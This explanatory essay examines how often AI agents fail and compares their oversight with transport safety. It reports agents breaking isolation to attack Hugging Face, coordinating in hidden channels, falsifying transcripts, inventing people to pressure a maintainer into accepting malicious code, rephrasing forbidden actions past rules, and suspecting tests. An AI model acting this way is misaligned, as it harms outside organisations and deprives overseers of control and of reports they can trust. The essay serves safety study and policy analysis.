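METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task can be before a model becomes unreliable. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to complete it. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80 percent horizon is the shorter length at which it succeeds 80 percent of the time.

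METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the 50 percent horizon at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which was released nine months later. METR has since lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20 percent. It put Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

METR fits a curve in which the odds of failure rise with task length. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has a 50 percent horizon of one hour and an 80 percent horizon of 12 minutes. The curve is then:

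odds of failure = (task length ÷ 50 percent horizon)^0.86

This model fails a 30-minute task about 36 percent of the time. If its successor has horizons four times as long, it fails the same task 14 percent of the time. But if users respond by assigning it two-hour tasks, the failure rate returns to 36 percent, and with four-hour tasks it rises to 50 percent. Users would then see no improvement, even though a benchmark with fixed tasks would show a large one, and each failure would waste more work.

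Most failures that METR counts are unfinished or incorrect jobs that hurt nobody, so we can learn little about reckless actions from time horizons. Misbehaviour can still distort the measurements. METR (2026) found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model in its hacking tests sometimes cheated, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). AISI defines cheating as taking an out-of-scope or prohibited action to achieve the goal. Sol attempted it in 12.6 percent of runs and Mythos Preview in 7.8 percent. These rates don't measure severity, because they cover everything from a harmless shortcut to an attack on someone else's computer.

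### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills on tasks, some of which were impossible because of mistakes in the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that the agents were running with reduced safeguards and also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems. An unreleased OpenAI research model was mainly responsible.

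Outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. They appeared to be looking mainly for information about how the test was scored. The researchers relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyse the records.

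OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 attackers were at most about 3.5 percent of them. That percentage can't be used as a failure rate for other work, because most of the attackers joined an effort that others had started and so did not act independently. One could also count the event as a single failure instead of 700, which would make the frequency 700 times lower.

### Unsanctioned actions in AISI's tests

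Later that month, agents in one of AISI's own hacking tests acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* gives totals from which the figures for each model follow:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, but it considers several cases to have come close, because only people's vigilance stopped the agents.

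Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 21 percent of its runs, even though Anthropic had ranked it close to its best-aligned model. The conditions were unusual, because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. Some prompts also wrongly implied that the task had no legitimate solution. OpenAI notes that the instructions named several systems as off limits but did not explain how the agents could use the internet. Some agents still took unsanctioned actions when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

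The nine runs were not independent either. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents reused accounts it had left behind, so the 21 percent is a poor estimate even for repeats of the same test.

### Conflicting results for GPT-6 Astra

AISI then built a simulation based on recent cases in which models had attacked real software projects. Astra faced a difficult hacking task with what looked like internet access, though it could not reach any real system. According to OpenAI's summary, Astra took malicious actions in 60 of 499 runs (12 percent) when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4 percent) when they ruled it out more explicitly.

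Astra also did worse than its predecessor, Sol, in AISI's simulated comparison. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that, with OpenAI's hacking filters switched off, Astra completed an attack nobody had asked for in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for Sol.

OpenAI's test of a similar failure had the opposite result. The company used lessons from the Hugging Face intrusion to build a test of whether models go beyond their authorised targets when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI reports that, without the usual safeguards, Sol did so in 48 percent of cases and Astra in none.

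| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: severe flags on simulated programming tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| OpenAI: unintended outcomes in workplace tasks designed to cause mistakes | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| OpenAI: exceeding authorised targets on hard or impossible tasks | 48% | 0% |
| AISI: completing an unrequested attack in simulation | 6.3% | 29.2% |

The conflict may have arisen because training corrected the kind of failure seen at Hugging Face but not related ones. Differences in skill may also contribute, since AISI's comparison counts completed attacks and so leaves out any failed attempts by weaker models. Astra also frequently considered whether AISI's environment was simulated. If it attacked only when it had correctly recognised a simulation, the result would be much weaker evidence about how it acts on real systems. AISI hasn't established whether that was the case,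 and notes that other companies' models have wrongly described real systems as simulated before acting outside their scope.

These tests can still show which situations are dangerous and whether changing the instructions helps. But except for OpenAI's simulated programming tasks, they use situations designed to provoke failure, so their percentages don't estimate how often an agent fails in ordinary work. OpenAI's tasks came from everyday work inside the company, so their rates are more informative, but the company warns that outside customers' use differs.

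### The missing task count and severity scale

In June 2026, METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* listed 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. The list can't be used to calculate a failure rate. METR chose 18 of the cases as the most interesting from its own evaluations, where it had found more than 100 successful cheats. Of the 24 that came from public documents, 21 were in Anthropic's system cards. Anthropic's models may fail more often than others, or the company may disclose more.

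None of the 44 agents had effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught them all. In the Hugging Face intrusion a month later, agents falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts that METR examined. Severe failures may therefore be harder to count than mild ones.

Even a count of severe incidents would need an agreed definition of severity. OpenAI, METR and AISI each define it differently, and none of their scales measures the harm that occurred. OpenAI reserves level 4 on its severity scale for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan, so an agent that carelessly deleted a company's only copy of its records would rank below one that took a harmless first step in such a plan. METR's tiers depend on how much oversight would have been needed to catch or stop the agent, while AISI judges each action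 by its potential for real-world harm.

Developers could fill much of this gap by publishing the number of tasks their agents carry out, broken down by length and by the access the agent had, along with every incident above a fixed level of damage. The Decoder reports that METR has asked for outside investigators to be allowed to search training data for earlier incidents of the same kind, which would help establish how often they happen.

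Measuring the rate of rare, severe failures would take a large number of tasks. OpenAI's simulation produced no level 4 flags in 54,218 tasks, but by the rule of three the true rate could still be as high as one in 18,000. At that rate, a company whose agents carried out a million such tasks a day would have about 55 level 4 failures daily.

### What the evidence can settle

Agents have introduced new types of failure. Without being asked, hundreds of programs that were supposed to work separately organised a joint attack, and an agent invented people to deceive a stranger. These cases don't show how common such failures are, or whether they outweigh the human mistakes that agents prevent.

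It is still unclear whether the remaining failures are worse on average. Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview suggests they are, while OpenAI's simulated tasks suggest they are slightly less severe. The two companies studied different models and judged severity differently, and neither compared agents with people doing the same work.

There is a real tradeoff only if severe failures become more common per task, and we don't yet have the evidence to test whether they do. The best evidence that they do is AISI's comparison of Astra and Sol, in which the newer model completed severe attacks more often, although it committed fewer minor violations in OpenAI's tests. But the attacks were simulated, with the filters off, in a situation designed to provoke them. Nobody outside the companies knows how many severe failures occur in ordinary use, or how many tasks the agents perform.

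## Where the transport precedents fit AI agents and where they fail

Without a count of severe failures per task, anyone predicting how AI agents will fail has to compare them with older kinds of automation. The comparison is sound where the same mechanism causes failures in both, and several mechanisms that cause transport accidents also apply to agents.

### Lessons that carry over

A supervisor who has watched a system succeed many times checks it less carefully. This is a human tendency, so it should apply to someone approving an agent's actions as much as it did to the Uber operator in Tempe. The operator could have looked at the road, but someone reviewing an agent's work often depends on the agent's own report. *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent may complete only the first and last steps of a five-step job and still report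 that it completed all five.

Weak supervision is not a reason to remove people altogether. Pilots manage a malfunction on 20 percent of normal flights, according to a paper by NASA cognitive scientist Jon Holbrook, as described by the aviation news site The Air Current. By extrapolation, pilots intervene more than 157,000 times for each serious accident to which pilot error contributes. Many of those malfunctions were probably harmless, so the ratio doesn't measure how many accidents they prevented. But a company that replaces people with agents loses their corrections as well as their errors, and accident statistics record only the errors.

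A software defect affects every copy of that version, as with MCAS on the 737 MAX. Likewise, everyone who uses the same AI model is exposed to the same weaknesses. Macrae (2021) gives the example of a bias in a widely used diagnostic system that harms the care of many patients. Bellay and colleagues note that a small change in a language model's input can cause a large change in its behaviour. One defect may therefore look like many unrelated mistakes, whereas the two MAX crashes were similar enough for investigators to connect them.

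Narrow safeguards such as terrain warnings made one type of accident much rarer. The nearest equivalent for an agent is a control outside the model, such as a database account that can't delete anything or a payment system that blocks transfers above a limit. Such a control works however the model reasons. Bellay and colleagues recommend restricting agents to commands that other software can check. They treat the agent as a fallible worker, much as aviation treats a pilot, and don't rely on training to remove its errors. The AI INSIGHT Act, which House Republicans introduced in November 2026, would similarly let agencies limit each agent on US government networks to the access its job requires, monitor it and shut it off, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*.

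The safeguard also has to be independent, which is difficult if it is another language model with similar training and blind spots. An agent may reject a forbidden action at first, then rephrase it until one version gets past the rule. It may also split the action into steps that each look harmless.

A limited operating domain keeps a system in conditions its developers have tested. An agent that only sorts invoices and has no web access will seldom meet anything unfamiliar. A robotaxi's domain is easier to define, because a map shows which roads it includes. But an invoice can contain text that someone wrote to mislead the agent. The agent's tools can also differ from their descriptions, as in Bellay and colleagues' example of a function labelled "deliver pizza" that might fire a cannon.

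Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses after their recall. Before the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI also had a problem return after a fix. In June 2026 the company noticed unusual traffic between its test agents and blocked it without working out what they were doing, according to Scott Alexander's blog post *Nicholas Decker in Hell*. In July the agents found another way to communicate. Blocking one channel doesn't change whatever in the agents' training led them to look for it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR now wants investigations to establish whether a developer's planned fixes would address the root cause.

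### Where the comparison breaks down

A car crash can hurt the people in the vehicles and anyone close by, and an airliner crash can kill several hundred. Because the largest loss is roughly known, a limit on frequency also gives a limit on expected harm:

highest expected harm = highest plausible failure rate × largest possible loss

Suppose an agent has at most one severe failure per million tasks. If the worst failure would cost 10,000 dollars, the expected harm is at most one cent per task. If it would cost 10 billion dollars, the expected harm could be as high as 10,000 dollars per task, which is too high to be reassuring. An agent with network access can reach other organisations' systems, so its largest possible loss is hard to state. Tight permissions can limit that loss, but only if they hold, and the isolation around OpenAI's test agents failed.

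Aircraft types stay in service for decades, so evidence about each design accumulates. Aviation engineers who use machine learning try to preserve this advantage. *Certifying AI for Safety Critical Aircraft Systems*, from Acubed, an Airbus innovation centre, explains that developers of an automatic landing system train it on the ground until it performs well enough, then freeze it before testing it in flight. AI companies, by contrast, replace their leading models within months. Airliner software changes too, but an update such as the A320's L104 alters only some functions, whereas a new AI model can behave differently at every task.

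Flights and miles are also easier to count than tasks, which vary so much in length that failures per task can rise just because people assign longer jobs. Counting hours of work would help, but an hour spent summarising documents carries much less risk than an hour spent changing a bank's software.

A robotaxi can usually stop safely, although it may block the road. Stopping an agent prevents further actions but doesn't undo the messages it has sent or the code it has published. In AISI's test in July, later agents reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. The contrast with transport is limited, though, because an airliner can't stop in mid-air either, and some digital damage is much easier to repair than a crash. A company with a good backup, for example, can restore deleted files. Irreversible actions therefore have the greatest need for a person's approval. Requiring approval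 only for those actions would also leave the supervisor with fewer routine requests to click through.

Agents have coordinated with one another, and GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning sometimes showed that it suspected a test. Terrain-warning equipment doesn't coordinate with the units in other aircraft or behave differently because it has recognised a certification test. Agents also face people who deliberately search for inputs that make them fail. Satellite spoofing is the closest equivalent in aviation, though airliners are often not its intended target. A low failure rate in ordinary use gives little protection against a persistent attacker. If each attempt has an independent one-in-a-million chance of success, an attacker who automates a million attempts has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

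### What three million clean tasks would prove

Suppose a company wants to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its agent has fewer than one severe failure per million tasks. By the rule of three, the company needs about 3 million tasks in a row without a severe failure. One failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 million tasks, and two raise it to about 6.3 million.

Agents can build up such numbers much faster than aircraft can. At 100,000 tasks a day, reaching 3 million would take a month. At 10,000 a day, it would take 300 days, and the developer may have replaced the model by then. Large AI companies could therefore collect this evidence for each version, but most of their customers could not.

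The tasks must come from the same version of the model and the same mix of work, and someone has to notice any failure that occurs:

| Situation after 3 million tasks with no known severe failure | Upper limit on severe failures |
|---|---|
| Same model, same work, reliable checks | 1 per million tasks |
| Checks catch only half of severe failures | 2 per million |
| Work on live systems rises from 1% of tasks to 50% | About 50 per million |
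| Agent gets a dangerous permission it never had before | No useful limit for tasks that use it |
| New model replaces the old one | No limit from the old tasks alone |

The third row shows how much a change in permissions can matter even when the model stays the same. If only 1 percent of the original tasks gave the agent access to live systems, the company has 30,000 relevant tasks, and the other 2.97 million provide almost no evidence about work on live systems. By the rule of three, the severe failure rate on such work could be as high as 1 in 10,000. If half of all tasks then involve live systems, the overall rate could be as high as about 50 per million.

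Successive models from one developer have a lot in common, so treating a new model as completely unknown is too strict. But even a small chance of a bad change can outweigh a long clean record. Suppose, with invented figures, that the old model fails severely once per million tasks, and that the new one has a 90 percent chance of matching that rate and a 10 percent chance of failing severely once per 10,000 tasks. The new model's expected rate is then about 11 severe failures per million tasks, nearly all of it from the bad case.

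A change that large would show up quickly, though. After 30,000 clean tasks on the new model, the chance of the bad case falls from 10 percent to about 0.6 percent, and the expected rate falls to about 1.6 per million. So a company can learn a lot by first giving a new model to a small share of users, with the same permissions as the old one. It would still need millions of tasks to distinguish a rate of one per million from three per million.

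These calculations assume that tasks fail independently. If 3,000 groups of 1,000 agents did the 3 million tasks, and all the agents in a group could fail together, the company would have only 3,000 independent trials. It could then rule out only joint failure rates above one group in 1,000.

### Who investigates, certifies and halts AI agents

Aviation relies on the separation between airlines, regulators and accident investigators as well as on statistics. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of ways to govern AI models while they are in use, highlights this separation and argues that without it, operators tend to suppress reports or regulators politicise them.

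| | Transport | AI agents in the United States, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent investigation | Public agencies with legal powers | Developers investigate themselves and sometimes admit outsiders |
| Compulsory reporting | Airline accidents and many automated-car crashes | Bills would expand it |
| Approval before use | Required for airliner designs, while carmakers certify their own cars | Voluntary government access to leading models |
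| Power to halt a fleet | Regulators ground aircraft and suspend robotaxi permits | Mostly the developer's decision |

The Hugging Face investigation depended on OpenAI granting access voluntarily, but it produced far more detail than a company statement would have. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. OpenAI decided which dates were in scope and could redact the report. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, apart from cases the report points out. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation, which would trace misbehaviour to particular training runs, could take weeks or months.

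Critics see a conflict of interest in letting AI companies investigate their own agents' break-ins, according to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*. Congress has two proposals for an independent board. Senator Markey's bill would create a five-member board that could subpoena evidence and would have to publish its findings. The board would also collect voluntary, anonymised reports of near misses and examine failures by regulators, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*.

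The ROOT CAUSE Act, which Representatives Morgan Luttrell and Ritchie Torres introduced on 18 November 2026, would put the board inside CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* reports that the board's reviews would not assign civil or criminal liability. This follows aviation practice and should make witnesses more candid. Markey's independent board seems better placed to criticise the government, since a board inside CISA might have to judge CISA's part in an incident. Both bills focus on cybersecurity, so they might not cover an agent that carelessly deleted a hospital's records.

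By the end of November 2026, Congress had not settled what companies must report. A revised version of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on advanced AI, would expand safety incident reporting, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Members of the House have also formed a caucus that plans to assess the causes of AI incidents and inform Congress's response. The European Union's AI Act already has a framework for incident reports. *Beyond Training* discusses the legal scholar Chatzipanagiotis's proposal to improve that framework by separating reporting from liability and setting up independent investigators.

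Existing public incident databases weren't designed for agents. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) compares four of them. The AI Incident Database has optional fields for a system's autonomy and the causes of its failure, but the other three don't explicitly record how the agent failed. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) used the views of 23 experts to draft a report form that covers an agent's autonomy, its memory, the work it delegated and its interactions with other agents. The experts also warned that reports could leak confidential information and that attackers could target the reporting process. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) proposes that investigators also examine the training and design choices that made an incident more likely.

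*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) warns that collecting reports doesn't by itself reduce risk. In a recent example from aviation, nobody actively monitored the TCAS data before the Washington collision. Reports of agents' failures would also need to include a count of tasks, or they would have the same weakness as Tesla's monthly crash reports.

Approval before release is voluntary. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 lets developers give the government access to a leading model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the order states it doesn't authorise compulsory licensing. A bill introduced in November, the American AI Security Act, would require the National Security Agency to review a model for 30 days, with a possible extension of 30 more, before release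 and again after any substantial modification.

Repeating the review after each major change would help with evidence that expires. But the reviewers would look for abilities that could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack or build a chemical, biological or radiological weapon, so a model could pass and still be a careless agent. Giving an approved model new permissions also might not trigger another review, because the model itself would be the same. Certifying agents rather than models would require standards for how agents behave. *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026) reports that in November Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds asked the White House for strong security standards for autonomous agents.

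Halting a model can be technically easier than grounding aircraft. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can cut off every user at once, though it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. Deciding who can order a halt is harder. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to have the authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, according to Lau and colleagues. Such authority might matter, since Waymo withdrew from freeways only after California's order.

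### The debate over aviation as a model

In *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* (2025), aviation professor James Higgins argues that AI companies should cooperate on safety as airlines do. Aviation once learned mainly from accidents, he writes. It added landing-gear warnings, for example, only after pilots had forgotten to lower the gear. After the Commercial Aviation Safety Team formed in 1997, airlines shared safety data and agreed not to compete on safety. Analysts now study data from ordinary flights to see whether approaches to a runway are becoming riskier before anyone crashes. Higgins wants a similar body for AI and a button in every AI product that reports unsafe results to both the company and that body.

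The best objection is that AI companies have more to lose by sharing than airlines do. They compete partly on safety, and a record of an agent's work may contain a customer's private data or reveal how the developer trained the model. Higgins would presumably answer that airlines had sensitive data too, and handled it with anonymous reports that carried no punishment. That seems right for ordinary mistakes but is less convincing for the most serious incidents, where a company would have to disclose details that could help attackers or invite lawsuits.

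The World Economic Forum's *How can the aviation industry make AI safer?* also proposes licences for people who build or operate AI systems, and training modelled on crew resource management. Airlines developed that training after a 1978 flight from Denver ran out of fuel and crashed near Portland, killing ten people. The plane ran out because the crew had not made the captain understand how little fuel was left. AI developers could adopt the training now, since staff who hesitate to contradict a manager are a problem in any industry. Licences are harder to justify, because examiners need agreed safe practices to test candidates on, and the field has none for agents.

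An article in The Air Current on pilotless air taxis credits airline safety to aircraft design, maintenance, airports, procedures and air traffic control working together. It argues that air-taxi operators could become safe enough by adopting the same protections, even with human pilots. Its example of a weaker system is the 2020 helicopter crash that killed Kobe Bryant and eight others. The pilot flew into cloud and became disoriented, but he also lacked practical instrument routes for helicopters and was under pressure to complete the trip. The same reasoning applies to AI agents, although the article doesn't discuss them. A company that installs a capable agent without access limits, logs or backups is adopting automation without the kind of surrounding protections that airlines rely on.

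The sharpest disagreement is over whether finding and fixing faults will be enough. The economics blogger Nicholas Decker argues in *AI Alignment is the Default* that aviation has no grand theory of crashes. Engineers find metal fatigue in an engine, require inspections and move on to the next problem. They also test, monitor and build in redundancy, so they don't have to wait for crashes. Decker expects the same approach to work for AI, with AI systems monitoring one another, and doubts that anyone can make a system safe before it exists. He was criticising AI 2040, a plan to pause AI development at an advanced level and study how to make the systems safe. A reader replied that researchers would be working with real, highly capable systems during such a pause.

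Alexander answers Decker with a parable in which demons enslave a man and beat him whenever he makes a mistake or tries to escape. The man soon behaves well, so the demons plan to make a million copies of him and give them superhuman strength. His obedience while he is weak doesn't show what the copies will do once nobody can punish them. Aircraft don't present this problem, because they have no motive to fly well during testing and badly afterwards. Alexander also argues that if developers reward agents for passing impossible tests and punish only the cheating they detect, the agents learn to avoid detection.

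The parable depends on agents having something like the man's wish to escape, which is the point in dispute. Alexander himself places AI somewhere between aircraft and people. He also concedes that bad habits from this kind of training don't seem to spread immediately to other situations, and that OpenAI may well fix the particular fault behind the Hugging Face intrusion.

Decker is probably right about most agent failures, which are visible, repeatable and small enough to survive. His method works less well when agents conceal what they did, because engineers can't fix a fault they never see, or when a failure is so large that there is no second attempt. A dishonest bank employee is a closer precedent for agents that conceal their actions. Banks limit how much money any one employee can move, require a second signature for large transfers and keep the records where that employee can't alter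 them.
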